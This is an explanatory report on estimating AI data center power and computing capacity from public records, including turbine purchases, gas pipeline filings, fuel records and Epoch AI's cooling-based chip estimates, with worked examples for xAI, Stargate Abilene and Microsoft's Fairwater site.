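SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 3, describes two turbine purchases. Between January and March the company agreed to buy $925 million of turbines for its AI infrastructure, with commitments running through 2029. On April 30 it agreed to pay about $2 billion for mobile gas turbines and related equipment, and expected to complete that deal in May. It described each seller only as an "unaffiliated third party".

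SpaceX did not give the capacity of the turbines in either note, but prices from other deals allow a rough estimate. Crusoe agreed to pay the aircraft company Boom Supersonic $1.25 billion for 1.21 GW of turbines, or about $1 million per megawatt. At that price, SpaceX's two purchases would come to roughly 0.9 GW and 2 GW. The true capacities could be well below these estimates, since SpaceX's larger purchase includes other equipment and buyers may pay extra for mobile turbines that are available immediately.

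The notes also gave no location for the turbines beyond SpaceX's "data centers". The $2 billion purchase might have supplied new machines for Southaven, where the fleet grew from 46 on May 2 to 69 by July, or for the temporary plant that SpaceX registered near Brownsville in September. SpaceX might also have bought turbines it was already renting, in which case the purchase would have added no capacity. The seller agreed to help run the turbines after the sale, which would fit that explanation.

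The filing is more helpful on ownership. SpaceX lists CTC Property LLC, which holds the Memphis air permit, as a subsidiary, so connecting it to xAI no longer depends on a shared mailing address. The filing also lists MZX among the xAI subsidiaries that guaranteed the company's debt, along with CTC Holding LLC, AIQ Phase LLC and LLZ Build LLC. The last three are worth searching for in permit databases.

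SpaceX's purchases from Tesla appear in more detail because Elon Musk runs both companies. SpaceX bought $34 million of Tesla's Megapack batteries in the first quarter of 2026 and another $269 million in April. The increase suggests a large expansion of on-site power, although SpaceX does not say at which site.

### Turbine rental companies

Musk also bought APR Energy, a Florida company that rents out mobile gas turbines. According to Electrek's *Elon Musk quietly buys a $1 billion gas turbine company*, there was no press release, and the deal came to light through a Federal Trade Commission notice dated May 14, 2026. The commission reviews large mergers and publishes a notice when it ends a review early.

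The price can be calculated from what a minority shareholder received. Latitude Media's *What to know about Elon Musk's billion dollar turbine deal* explains that Duos, a listed company with 5 percent of APR's parent, reported receiving about $50.4 million for its stake, which implies just over $1 billion for the whole company.

The APR deal is probably not the $2 billion purchase in SpaceX's filing, although both were due to close in May. The federal notice names Musk personally as the buyer of APR, while SpaceX was buying equipment in its own name, at about twice the price.

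APR's fleet is easier to establish than SpaceX's purchases. Peck reports in *APR increases power generation capacity to 1.1GW* that the company bought eight turbines and went from 850 MW to more than 1.1 GW, an average of at least 31 MW per new turbine. *Musk Becomes an IPP* (2026), an investment bank's note, lists the earlier fleet as 30 TM2500s, which averages about 28 MW each. xAI's consultant rated the same model at 22 to 25 MW in Southaven. A rental company's stated capacity can therefore exceed the capacity listed for the same turbines in a permit or court exhibit.

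APR does not name its AI customers, but its descriptions have become more specific. In February 2025 it announced that it had installed four turbines, totaling about 100 MW, for "a major U.S.-based AI hyperscaler". It later claimed 375 MW on its website for "the largest AI training system in the U.S." That could well be Colossus, which xAI has promoted in similar terms. If so, the turbine counts at Memphis and Southaven may already include the 375 MW, and adding it again would overstate xAI's capacity.

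Solaris, another turbine supplier, also left its customer unnamed when it raised money, telling investors that it would buy more gas turbines "to support customer activity". 512 Pixels' *xAI May Turn to North Mississippi for Powering Second Memphis Site* cited that statement along with a reporter's sighting of several idle turbines behind a self-storage facility in Southaven. The turbines were of a brand that xAI had used in Memphis. SpaceX's filing later gave firmer evidence of a connection by listing an $80 million stake in Stateline Power, a joint venture with Solaris.

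### Manufacturers' order books

Direct orders from a manufacturer can give earlier warning than a rental. Crusoe ordered 10 turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024, and a 10-turbine plant was complete at Abilene 13 months later, in January 2026. Crusoe ordered another 19 in June 2025, bringing its total to nearly 1 GW. In December 2025 it ordered 29 more from Boom, with the first deliveries due in 2027.

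The later orders are much harder to match to a site. Crusoe develops several campuses, and Thomas forecasts 840 MW of its additional turbines in 2027 at "Stargate Abilene or other sites". Nebius's fuel cell contract with Bloom Energy covers an undisclosed U.S. site. Thomas thinks the site is the New Jersey campus that serves Microsoft, where Nebius has had trouble getting an air permit for gas engines.

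Sometimes another company buys the equipment for a data center. In January 2026 the utility American Electric Power exercised an option to buy $2.65 billion of fuel cells from Bloom. Thomas connects this order to Project Jade, Crusoe's planned campus in Wyoming, but neither company has confirmed it.

A manufacturer's total backlog is a poor measure of data center capacity. *Musk Becomes an IPP* puts Caterpillar's backlog at about $63 billion, up 79 percent, but Caterpillar also sells construction and mining machines. Thomas instead adds up the equipment in permits and at completed plants, which gives 8.8 GW for Caterpillar and 8.6 GW for GE Vernova. These figures cover only data centers and can be traced to individual sites, but they include plants that may never be built.

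Factory output is a better check on a developer's schedule. Bloom was making about 1 GW of fuel cells a year in mid-2026 and planned to double that by the end of the year. Project Jupiter, an OpenAI and Oracle campus in New Mexico, is to use up to 2.45 GW of Bloom's fuel cells. Even at the higher rate, Bloom would need more than a year to make that many, with none going to other customers, so Jupiter is unlikely to have all its power in 2027.

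Second-hand turbines don't appear in a manufacturer's new orders. Fermi America bought three used GE turbines from an industrial site in New Jersey for its campus near Amarillo. ProEnergy rebuilds engines from old Boeing 747s into 50 MW generators, and xAI has permission to install eight of them at Southaven.

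## Gas pipelines and fuel supply contracts

An off-grid gas plant may be missing from the federal power plant forms, but it still needs fuel, and at this scale nearly all of it comes by pipeline. At a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh, 1 GW of turbines burns 240,000 dekatherms (Dth) of gas a day. If an interstate pipeline delivers that gas, federal rules require the pipeline company to publish who has reserved space in the pipe and how much gas it schedules to each delivery point every day. For a plant with its own delivery point, the daily figure is close to the amount of gas the plant burns. However, many of the largest AI campuses get their gas from pipelines that stay within one state, whose operators publish far less.

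### From the pipeline to the turbine

Gas usually reaches a large plant through a lateral, a branch line from a main pipeline, with a meter station where the gas changes hands. An interstate pipeline company generally needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) before it builds a lateral. The application gives the route and capacity, and usually names the customers who have signed up. It can reveal a project long before construction starts. According to FERC's *Order Issuing Certificate* (2023), the pipeline company Equitrans applied in January 2022 to add 350,000 dekatherms (Dth) a day of capacity and received its certificate 17 months later.

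FERC also publishes a list of major pending applications, with each project's docket number, states, filing date, length and capacity. One entry, from May 29, 2026, is a 12-mile lateral in Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio that could carry 265 million cubic feet a day, enough to generate about 1.1 GW at a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh. The list does not include customers, so a reader has to open the docket to find out whether the gas is for a data center.

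Smaller additions leave fewer records because most interstate pipelines hold a blanket certificate, which lets them add many delivery points with only a notice to FERC or an entry in an annual report. But FERC sometimes approves a single meter station, such as the $4.1 million one in Pennsylvania described in Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC approves Kinder Morgan NGPL expansion, new Rover Pipeline delivery point*.

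The capacity covered by a certificate may also end before the gas reaches its final user. FERC's (2023) order on a project by the pipeline company Transco describes 105,000 Dth a day of new capacity that ends at a meter station in Greensville County, Virginia. Another pipeline, Columbia, carries the gas from there, so anyone tracing it further also needs Columbia's records.

Filings for a pipeline within one state go to state agencies, such as the Railroad Commission in Texas. The Ohio Power Siting Board's *Application Requirement Matrix for Gas Pipelines* (2026) lists which application each kind of pipeline project needs, including one that adds a compressor station.

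Another record is the notice that an operator must send the federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) at least 60 days before building 10 miles or more of new pipeline. One such notice, PHMSA's *National Registry Notification* (2026), covers a line that the pipeline company Williams is building to a data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah. It describes 18.9 miles of 20-inch pipe, with field work to start on April 6, 2026 and gas to flow from November 30. The notice refers only to "a customer", but S&P Global reporters DiChristopher and Staines (2026) identify the data center as Meta's.

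Once the pipe exists, somebody has to reserve space in it and buy the gas, often under separate contracts with different companies. Under a firm transportation contract, the pipeline company must carry the customer's gas every day, up to a fixed quantity. The customer, called the shipper, pays for that space whether or not it uses it. Interruptible service is cheaper, but the pipeline company provides it only when there is room.

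| Step | Document | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| New interstate lateral or meter station | Certificate application, or notice under a blanket certificate | FERC's online dockets |
| New line within one state | State permit or siting case; federal safety notice for 10 miles or more | State agency websites; records requests |
| Space in the pipeline | Transportation contract | Pipeline's website and FERC if interstate; otherwise mainly company announcements |
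| The gas itself | Supply contract | Usually private, unless a listed company discloses it |
| Delivery by a local gas utility | Service agreement | State utility commission or city utility, often with the quantity withheld |

### Converting gas to megawatts

Pipeline contracts state a quantity of energy per day. To convert it to average electrical output:

average MW = Dth per day × 1,000,000 ÷ heat rate ÷ 24,000

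At 10,000 Btu per kWh, 100,000 Dth a day produces 10 million kWh, an average of about 417 MW. The heat rate makes a large difference, as these figures for the same 100,000 Dth show:

| Equipment | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | Average output (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | 6,060 | 688 |
| Gas engines | 8,600 | 485 |
| Round figure for simple turbines | 10,000 | 417 |
| Solar turbines like those in Memphis | 10,900 | 382 |
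| Smallest turbines xAI brought to Memphis | 11,500 | 362 |

An outsider who knows nothing about the equipment could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly two. The air permit can narrow the range a great deal, which is a good reason to read the two records together.

Readers can also make mistakes with units. Some contracts use MMBtu, which is another name for dekatherms (Dth). Companies often announce gas by volume, and a million cubic feet of typical pipeline gas contains about 1,036 Dth. Pipelines in the United States sell gas by its higher heating value, which includes the heat in the water vapor that leaves with the exhaust, but turbine makers often leave that heat out of their heat rates. A heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kWh that leaves it out is equivalent to about 10,000 by higher heating value, so using 9,000 with a contract quantity would overestimate the output by about 11 percent.

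### The quarterly index of customers

Every interstate pipeline that carries gas for others has to list its firm customers at the start of each quarter. eCFR's *Reporting requirements for interstate pipelines*, the official online text of the rule, requires the list to give for each contract:

- the shipper's full legal name and any agent that manages its service
- the contract number, with start and end dates
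- the maximum daily quantity
- the points where gas enters and leaves the pipeline
- any corporate relationship between the pipeline and the shipper.

The pipeline posts the index on its website and files it with FERC. It has to keep each index online only until it posts the next one, so anyone following a data center should save copies.

In April 2026 National Fuel announced a $93 million project to add 94,000 Dth a day to a line in western Pennsylvania for a customer it did not disclose, according to DiChristopher and Staines. National Fuel's pipeline is interstate, so the shipper's name must still appear in the index once the contract is in force. That much gas would fuel about 390 MW of generation at 10,000 Btu per kWh.

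The name in the index may be unfamiliar or belong to an intermediary. Many large gas users buy from a marketer that holds the pipeline contract, and the index then lists the marketer. The intermediary can also be a utility. Bloomberg's *Entergy, Energy Transfer Sign Gas Supply Agreement in Louisiana* (2025) reports that the pipeline company Energy Transfer will carry 250,000 MMBtu a day for the utility Entergy from February 2028 to January 2048, to support projects such as Meta's data center in Richland Parish. The index should list Entergy, but it won't show how much of the gas is used to make electricity for Meta, because Entergy's plants also serve other customers.

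Shippers can also transfer pipeline capacity to each other. The index lists only permanent transfers, but the pipeline must post the others separately, with the names of both companies. It must post new firm contracts in the same way, no later than the shipper's first request to move gas. These postings include the rate and stay up for at least 90 days. A new contract can appear there weeks before the next index is published.

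Even a correctly identified contract shows only the maximum amount of gas a shipper can demand in a day. Williams has a 13-year contract to provide a large data center in the Northeast with 164 million cubic feet a day of Transco pipeline capacity, enough to generate about 700 MW at 10,000 Btu per kWh. DiChristopher and Staines report that the gas is meant to replace diesel for backup power, so the plant may burn almost none of it on most days.

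### Daily scheduled quantities

Before each day's deliveries, shippers tell the pipeline operator how much gas they want moved and where. The operator checks that it has room and schedules the gas, and shippers can revise their orders several times during the day. Each time the operator schedules gas, it must post the scheduled amount and the capacity at every point on its system. A separate list gives each point's location, the date it became active and the company on the other side of the connection, if there is one.

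If a data center's gas plant has its own delivery point and the scheduled quantity there rises from 30,000 Dth a day in March to 90,000 in May, the plant's average output has risen from 125 to 375 MW, assuming it uses 10,000 Btu per kWh. Anyone could see the increase online within a day or so, while the federal plant reports would show it months later, if at all.

The posted figure is an order for gas, so it can differ from what the meter records, for example when a turbine trips or the site needs more power than its operator expected. Pipelines limit how far customers can stray from their schedules, especially in cold weather, so the differences should mostly cancel out over a month. Some customers have no-notice service, which lets them take gas without ordering it first. For these customers, the pipeline must post an estimate within three days and update it after the end of the month.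 None of these figures gives hourly output, so they cannot show a sudden drop in a data center's load.

The method fails more seriously when the delivery point serves more than one user. If a data center and an ordinary power plant take gas from the same point, only their combined total appears. An outsider can sometimes separate them by subtracting the power plant's fuel use, taken from EPA's hourly data. This isn't possible when the gas goes to a local utility, which mixes it with the supply for homes, hospitals and factories.

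When an interstate pipeline bypasses a local utility to deliver gas directly to a customer in the utility's territory, it must file a statement with FERC within 30 days of starting service. The statement confirms that the pipeline notified the utility and its regulator beforehand, and the filing date shows roughly when gas began to flow.

Pipelines within one state do not have to post daily flows. FERC tried to require this of the largest ones in 2008, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2011. Some in-state pipelines also carry gas for interstate trade, and FERC requires them to report only the contracts for that service. A delivery from a Texas gas field to a Texas data center can therefore be absent from federal records.

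Gas deliveries to an intrastate pipeline can still be tracked through the interstate pipelines that supply it. Williams's Utah pipeline counts as intrastate, but PHMSA's notice names its two interstate sources, MountainWest Pipeline's Goshen interconnect and a new delivery station that Kern River Gas Transmission will own. If each supplier has a separate delivery point for Williams's line, adding the two scheduled quantities would give the plant's daily gas supply. Adding the two contract quantities could greatly overstate it, because Williams may have reserved space on the second pipeline only as a backup.

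### Contracts in Texas and elsewhere

Energy Transfer has signed some of the largest known gas contracts for data centers. Its Texas deals run through in-state pipelines, so most public information about them comes from the companies. The table includes other suppliers' agreements for comparison. Its last column assumes 10,000 Btu per kWh and full use of the contracted gas.

| Supplier and customer | Quantity | Timing | First disclosed in | MW supported |
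|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Transfer and CloudBurst | Up to 450,000 MMBtu a day | At least 10 years from the first phase | Press release, February 2025 | 1,875 |
| Atmos Pipeline and an unnamed Texas data center | About 30 billion cubic feet a year | Not given | Company announcement, August 2025 | 355 |
| Energy Transfer and Oracle | About 900 million cubic feet a day | Not given | Trade press, November 2025 | 3,900 |
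| Energy Transfer and Nexus Hubbard | 150 million cubic feet a day | From the end of 2026 | Earnings call, May 2026 | 650 |
| One Gas and an Oklahoma data center | 20 million cubic feet a day | Not given | Company announcement, May 2026 | 86 |
| UGI and Prime Data Centers, Pennsylvania | More than 100,000 Dth a day | Within three to five years | Company announcement, May 2026 | 417 or more |

The CloudBurst contract shows that a contract can cover much more gas than the plant needs. Energy Transfer announced that its Oasis Pipeline would supply up to 450,000 MMBtu a day to a campus outside San Marcos, enough for about 1.2 GW according to the American Public Power Association. Taken literally, the two figures imply a heat rate of 15,600 Btu per kWh, worse than even the smallest turbines in Memphis. At 10,000 Btu per kWh, 1.2 GW would need 288,000 MMBtu a day, so CloudBurst probably reserved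 extra for growth or for days when the plant burns gas unevenly.

The contract was also conditional on CloudBurst and its customer making a final investment decision. Once a firm contract takes effect, the developer pays for pipeline space every day, so the contract is better evidence of serious plans than a Texas air permit that cost $900. A conditional contract is much weaker evidence because the developer may never have to pay for it.

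Oracle's contract also covers more gas than the generation Energy Transfer has described would need. Argus Media's *Energy Transfer to supply gas for Oracle AI* (2025) reports about 900 million cubic feet a day for three data centers, two of them in Texas, and says Energy Transfer planned to support 2.3 GW of VoltaGrid's generation for Oracle. Engines with a heat rate of 8,600 Btu per kWh would need only about half of that gas to produce 2.3 GW. Oracle may be planning other plants at the three sites, or it may have wanted a large reserve. Either way, it would be premature to estimate computing capacity from the full contract volume.

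Nexus Hubbard's contract, by contrast, is for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, which would fuel less than half of the planned 1.6 GW. DiChristopher and Staines report that this is the initial volume and that the agreement includes rights to increase the capacity.

The Atmos figure comes from S&P Global and is unusual because it covers a whole year. Thirty billion cubic feet a year averages about 85,000 Dth a day. If the plant uses that much, its average output is 355 MW, and its capacity must be higher to cover peaks and repairs. When a figure is a daily maximum, average use will normally be lower.

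Pipeline construction can also help date the start of a site. Infrastructure Brief reports that Fermi America and Energy Transfer planned a new connection just south of Fermi's campus near Amarillo, with first service targeted for early 2026. The finished connection would make on-site generation possible, but gas could reach the site long before most of the 5 GW of permitted turbines arrive.

### Williams's pipelines in Ohio

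In Ohio, Williams builds both the gas-fired power plants and the pipelines that feed them. Meta buys electricity from Williams, so it does not need to appear as a shipper in any gas contract. Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026) describes a 10-year agreement for Socrates the Younger that covers gas supply, pipelines, compression and power generation.

The names make these projects hard to follow. Will-Power OH owns the plants, and Will-Power Pipeline OH owns the pipeline, which is called Aristotle. The siting board calls the first two plants Socrates North and South, but Fortune (2026) calls them Plato North and South. Fortune reports that a 20-mile pipeline will open with them in late 2026.

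Early documents also did not identify the customer. Mangum Economics' *Project Socrates* (2025), a study commissioned by Williams, describes two 200 MW plants and two pipeline laterals, but the type of company that would use the power is blanked out. A word before "fiber networks" is missing even from the consultant's standard description of its expertise. Three months later, the siting board named Meta as the customer, Gas Processing News reported.

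Gas pipeline cases are numbered differently from power plant cases. NoticeRegistry's *Notice of Proposed Major Utility Facility* reproduces a newspaper notice for an Aristotle booster station in Fairfield County, due to start work in the third quarter of 2026. Its case number is 26-0123-GA-BLN, where "GA" marks a gas case. Power plant case numbers contain "EL" instead, so a search for power plants alone would miss it.

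Two 200 MW plants would burn roughly 83,000 to 96,000 Dth a day at full output, depending on whether they perform more like gas engines or simple turbines. Aristotle can carry more than its first customers need. DiChristopher and Staines report that Williams completed the first phase by May 2026 and deliberately built it large enough to serve later data centers. Its capacity therefore reflects what Williams hopes to sell along the route.

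Williams's capacity figures are about 36 percent higher than those in the siting records. It lists 340 MW for Socrates the Younger, which has a certificate for 250 MW, and 682 MW for Neo, which the state's records list as 500 MW. The consistent gap suggests that Williams counts all the installed machines, including spares, while the board lists what each plant will deliver. If so, the board's figure is better for estimating gas use. Williams also expects Socrates the Younger to start in the second half of 2028, about a year later than the pace of construction at the first plants would suggest.

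Some other pipelines become public through local disputes. McLaughlin (2026) reported in BG Independent News in July that a farming family near Bowling Green had refused to sell land to Will-Power for a pipeline to another Meta data center. The family sued to stop Williams from taking the land through eminent domain. Such lawsuits and land records can reveal a route before the pipeline operates, though they seldom include the daily quantity of gas.

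Utilities also build some of the pipelines. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Chesapeake, AEP to Build $10 Million Ohio Gas Pipeline for Data-Center Power* describes an in-state line for a fuel cell plant in central Ohio. Because the contract is with American Electric Power and the data center is unnamed, a search of gas records for the data center's owner would probably find nothing.

### The gas supply to xAI

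Colossus 1 in Memphis gets its gas through the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW). MLGW's *Quick Facts* (2024) lists a gas service agreement with xAI and a "Firm Transmission agreement" for use of the utility's gas pipeline. The second agreement suggests xAI could buy gas from another company and pay MLGW to deliver it. MLGW gave no quantity for either agreement.

The Daily Memphian reported in *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) that the turbines were already burning gas from a main xAI had built. In a public update the following May, MLGW (2025) described an existing 16-inch main in the road and an 8-inch tap xAI had paid for. The two accounts probably describe different parts of the same connection, with the utility's main in the road and xAI's line to the turbines.

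The air permit is a better guide to the size of the gas supply than pipe diameter alone, because flow also depends on pressure. If each of the 15 permitted turbines burns 180 million Btu an hour, they would need about 65,000 Dth a day at full load, or about 52,000 after the planned reduction to 12 turbines. The interstate pipelines' daily postings cannot show how much gas went to xAI, because the pipelines deliver to MLGW for the whole area.

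xAI's monthly gas bills for 2025 could show how much its turbines ran while the site was moving to grid power. Reporters have obtained copies of xAI's MLGW bills, and The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* (2026) reports that xAI spent more than $50 million on electricity that year. If the bills gave gas charges only in dollars, a reader would also need the rate to calculate how much gas xAI used, and the bills might not include gas bought from another supplier.

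The utility's records for xAI's second Memphis site, on Tulane Road, are mainly useful for ruling out sources of supply. In May 2025 MLGW wrote that the building had only a small domestic gas line and that it was studying a request from xAI for more. On July 22, MLGW (2025) announced that it had no new contracts there, was supplying about 0.5 MW of electricity and was not powering Colossus 2. Ten days later the first temporary turbines arrived across the state line in Southaven.

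The Southaven plant burns far more gas than the one in Memphis, and its paperwork does not name a supplier. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality lists an expected output for each of the 69 temporary turbines, which adds up to about 1,702 MW. At 10,000 Btu per kWh, running all of them would take about 408,000 Dth of gas a day. xAI may not have needed a new lateral, because earlier owners held permits for a power plant at the same address and could have left a gas connection behind.

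If an interstate pipeline supplies the plant directly, deliveries on this scale should be easy to find. The turbines on site in early January 2026 could have used about 121,000 Dth a day, so the scheduled quantity at the right delivery point might have more than tripled by mid-July. Few other customers would show such a rise. The scheduled quantities would also be the best available evidence of how heavily xAI was running its turbines, which cannot be determined from the photographs or the state's inventory. A local utility or an in-state pipeline between the interstate line and the plant could hide much of this pattern.

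### Why diesel leaves less of a record

Diesel arrives by truck, so it needs no certificate, meter station or reserved pipeline space. Data centers buy it from fuel distributors under private contracts, and the distributors do not post their deliveries. A site may go months between deliveries if it runs its generators only for testing.

Diesel tanks leave more records than diesel deliveries do. Federal law requires sites that store more than 10,000 pounds of diesel, or about 1,400 gallons, to report it every year to state and local emergency planners and the fire department. The report, called a Tier II form, lists where the fuel is stored and the largest amount on site during the year, often as a range. The name is unrelated to the Tier II class of diesel engines. Some states, including Virginia, also register large aboveground tanks. Federal rules require most of these sites to have a spill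 prevention plan, but the owner usually keeps it on site.

Fuel storage gives only a rough idea of a site's generating capacity. A 2.75 MW genset like those at Vantage's VA2 burns about 4,600 gallons a day at full load, so a site with 230,000 gallons of storage could hold one day of fuel for 50 such gensets or two days of fuel for 25.

Delivery records would be better evidence of actual fuel use. Air permits often require operators to keep a supplier's certificate for each load to prove that the fuel is low in sulfur, and the certificate normally gives the date and volume. Operators usually don't share these certificates unless an inspector asks for them. Deliveries also lag behind use because the generators first burn the fuel already in their tanks.

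During a long outage, counting the tanker trucks that deliver fuel over several days would give a crude estimate of a data center's load. A 90 MW load on generators like VA2's would need about 20 trucks a day, each carrying 7,500 gallons.

Some data centers are replacing diesel backup with gas, as the customer in Williams's 13-year contract plans to do. DiChristopher and Staines also report that Washington Gas signed its second agreement to supply backup generation at a Virginia data center, this one with a load of 15 MW. Williams's Transco contract should appear in the quarterly index, but Washington Gas is a local utility, so fuel for the Virginia site will be almost as hard to trace as diesel.

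## Estimating computing capacity from the records

Permits, power plant reports and gas records show a site's power supply in megawatts. To convert that into a number of AI chips, an analyst has to estimate how much of the power reaches the computers and which chips they contain. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a detailed method for this. In December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

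### From permits and images to IT power

Epoch AI starts with permits and satellite images. An air permit application lists the generators and sometimes includes blueprints showing how many buildings the developer plans. Satellite images help distinguish a data center from a warehouse, because a data center has large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation.

The cooling units are the main clue to IT power, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, the institute built a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove. Its inputs are the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor space. Two formulas then give the site's power:

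IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. This overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE.

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence for a site. Google's data centers averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, while one industry average for sites of 30 MW or more is 1.44. Peak PUE should be slightly higher than the average because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

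The cooling model's estimate for one building at a Google data center in Omaha is close to the capacity derived from a permit document. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1 to 1.2, the building's IT power would be about 175 to 210 MW.

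An analyst who starts from a power plant can skip the cooling model and divide the plant's usable output by the peak PUE.

### From IT power to chips

Most AI data centers use graphics processing units (GPUs), usually made by Nvidia. When a company has disclosed how many it installed, Epoch AI calculates IT power from the chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. This method is more reliable than counting cooling units, but companies seldom publish the required numbers.

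Usually the calculation has to run the other way, from power to chips, and the analyst must first work out the chip type. Epoch AI looks at which chips the company was buying and assumes that they take about three months to go into use. For a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025, for example, it assumes Nvidia's B200. The formula is then:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

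Chip power is the chip maker's power rating for one chip. The server overhead accounts for the power used by the other processors, memory and networking in the same server. The institute calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other makers' servers, it uses a combined ratio of 1.74 for the two overheads, taken from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server. At that ratio, a 1,000-watt chip needs 1,740 watts of IT power.

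To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts each site's capacity to H100-equivalents. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations per second, then divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the peak speed of Nvidia's older H100. Each GPU in a GB200 server counts as about 2.5 H100s.

An estimate of computing capacity can be wrong even when the power estimate is right, because it also depends on the chip type. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, records that in November 2026 the estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had decided that most of the chips there were other models, including a slower one that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

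### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, a factor of 1.4 gives a range of about 71 to 140 MW.

The evidence behind this figure is fairly thin. In the two cases where the institute knew a site's actual cooling capacity, its model was almost exactly right. For other sites, the institute could only compare the model's results with other estimates, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the results were 77 to 118 percent of those estimates. It had also tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Judging by product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

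The error margin also matters when comparing sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first at 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW. That 10 percent gap is too small to show which site is larger.

### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

OpenAI's Abilene campus has eight similar buildings, and Epoch AI found six sources of data on their power capacity. Some reported capacity directly, and others were Epoch AI's own estimates from cooling equipment and chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent.

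Other evidence supports a figure near the low end. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes two substations, of 200 MW and 1 GW, which together could supply 150 MW per building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Crusoe, the developer, has disclosed that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia rates the GPUs in its GB200 servers at 1,200 watts each, so 50,000 of them would need about 104 MW of IT power at the 1.74 ratio. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the building would need 146 MW in total.

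Oracle, which owns the chips, provided a further check in September 2026 when it told investors that six finished buildings represented 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Before revising its figures in October, the institute had projected 843 MW of IT power for all eight buildings, or about 105 MW each, which is only 2 percent higher. However, Crusoe had already reported 103 MW per building, so the institute's estimate may have drawn on a company figure from the start.

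The power plant at Abilene would have been a much worse guide to computing capacity, because the campus also takes power from the grid. The first 10 gas turbines have about 360 MW of capacity, enough for only two of the eight buildings.

Images can also make computing appear to start earlier than it did. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above on March 24, 2026, but on April 22 Oracle posted that 200 MW, the power of two buildings, was operational. Epoch AI had noticed fewer parked cars beside the newer pair and now estimates that they started in late May, two months after they looked finished.

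### The cooling mistake in Wisconsin

When Epoch AI applied its model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. It had treated the cooling units as evaporative towers and later learned that they were air-cooled condensers.

Cooling towers and coolers that only blow air over pipes can look alike from above because both have rows of large round fans. But evaporating water carries away a great deal of heat, so a cooling tower fan can serve many more computers. The Omaha towers remove about 15 MW of heat per fan. Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet across, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. If they all serve the first building, which Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts at 369 MW of IT power, each removes only about 2 MW.

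At a peak PUE of 1.2, 369 MW of IT power corresponds to 443 MW for the whole building. Lockwood, who maintains a reference page on the site, identifies the site as a 450 MW data center that Microsoft was known to be building. The original estimate of 1.5 GW was more than three times too high, far outside the usual margin. The factor of 1.4 is useful only if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. A permit that named the cooling units could have prevented this error.

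The forecasts for Wisconsin have also changed a lot. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of total power by late 2027, with four buildings, but described this as more speculative than its other estimates. In May 2026 an image showed that Microsoft had regraded part of the land for a new design, with nine buildings beyond the first two. Epoch AI now expects 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.7 GW of total power.

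The cooling model does not work for data centers without visible cooling fans. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI leaves them out of the model.

### From 495 MW at Southaven to a number of chips

In early January 2026 xAI had 27 temporary turbines at Southaven, with a combined capacity of 495 MW according to the NAACP's complaint. The simplest estimate assumes that all of them were running at full output and that the Colossus 2 data center had no other power. xAI is not one of the largest cloud companies and cools the site partly with air-cooled chillers, so 1.4 is a reasonable peak PUE.

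1. 495 MW ÷ 1.4 = 354 MW of IT power.
2. A GPU in a GB200 server uses 1,200 watts, and 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 watts of IT power.
3. 354 MW ÷ 2,088 watts = about 169,000 GPUs.
4. 169,000 × 2.53 = about 428,000 H100-equivalents.

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Power supply (MW) | IT power (MW) | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest estimate | 495 | 354 | 169,000 |
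| Each SMT-130 makes 16.5 MW, not 13 | 544 | 389 | 186,000 |
| Peak PUE of 1.2 | 495 | 413 | 198,000 |
| A quarter of capacity in reserve | 371 | 265 | 127,000 |
| Only the first 18 turbines in service | 354 | 253 | 121,000 |
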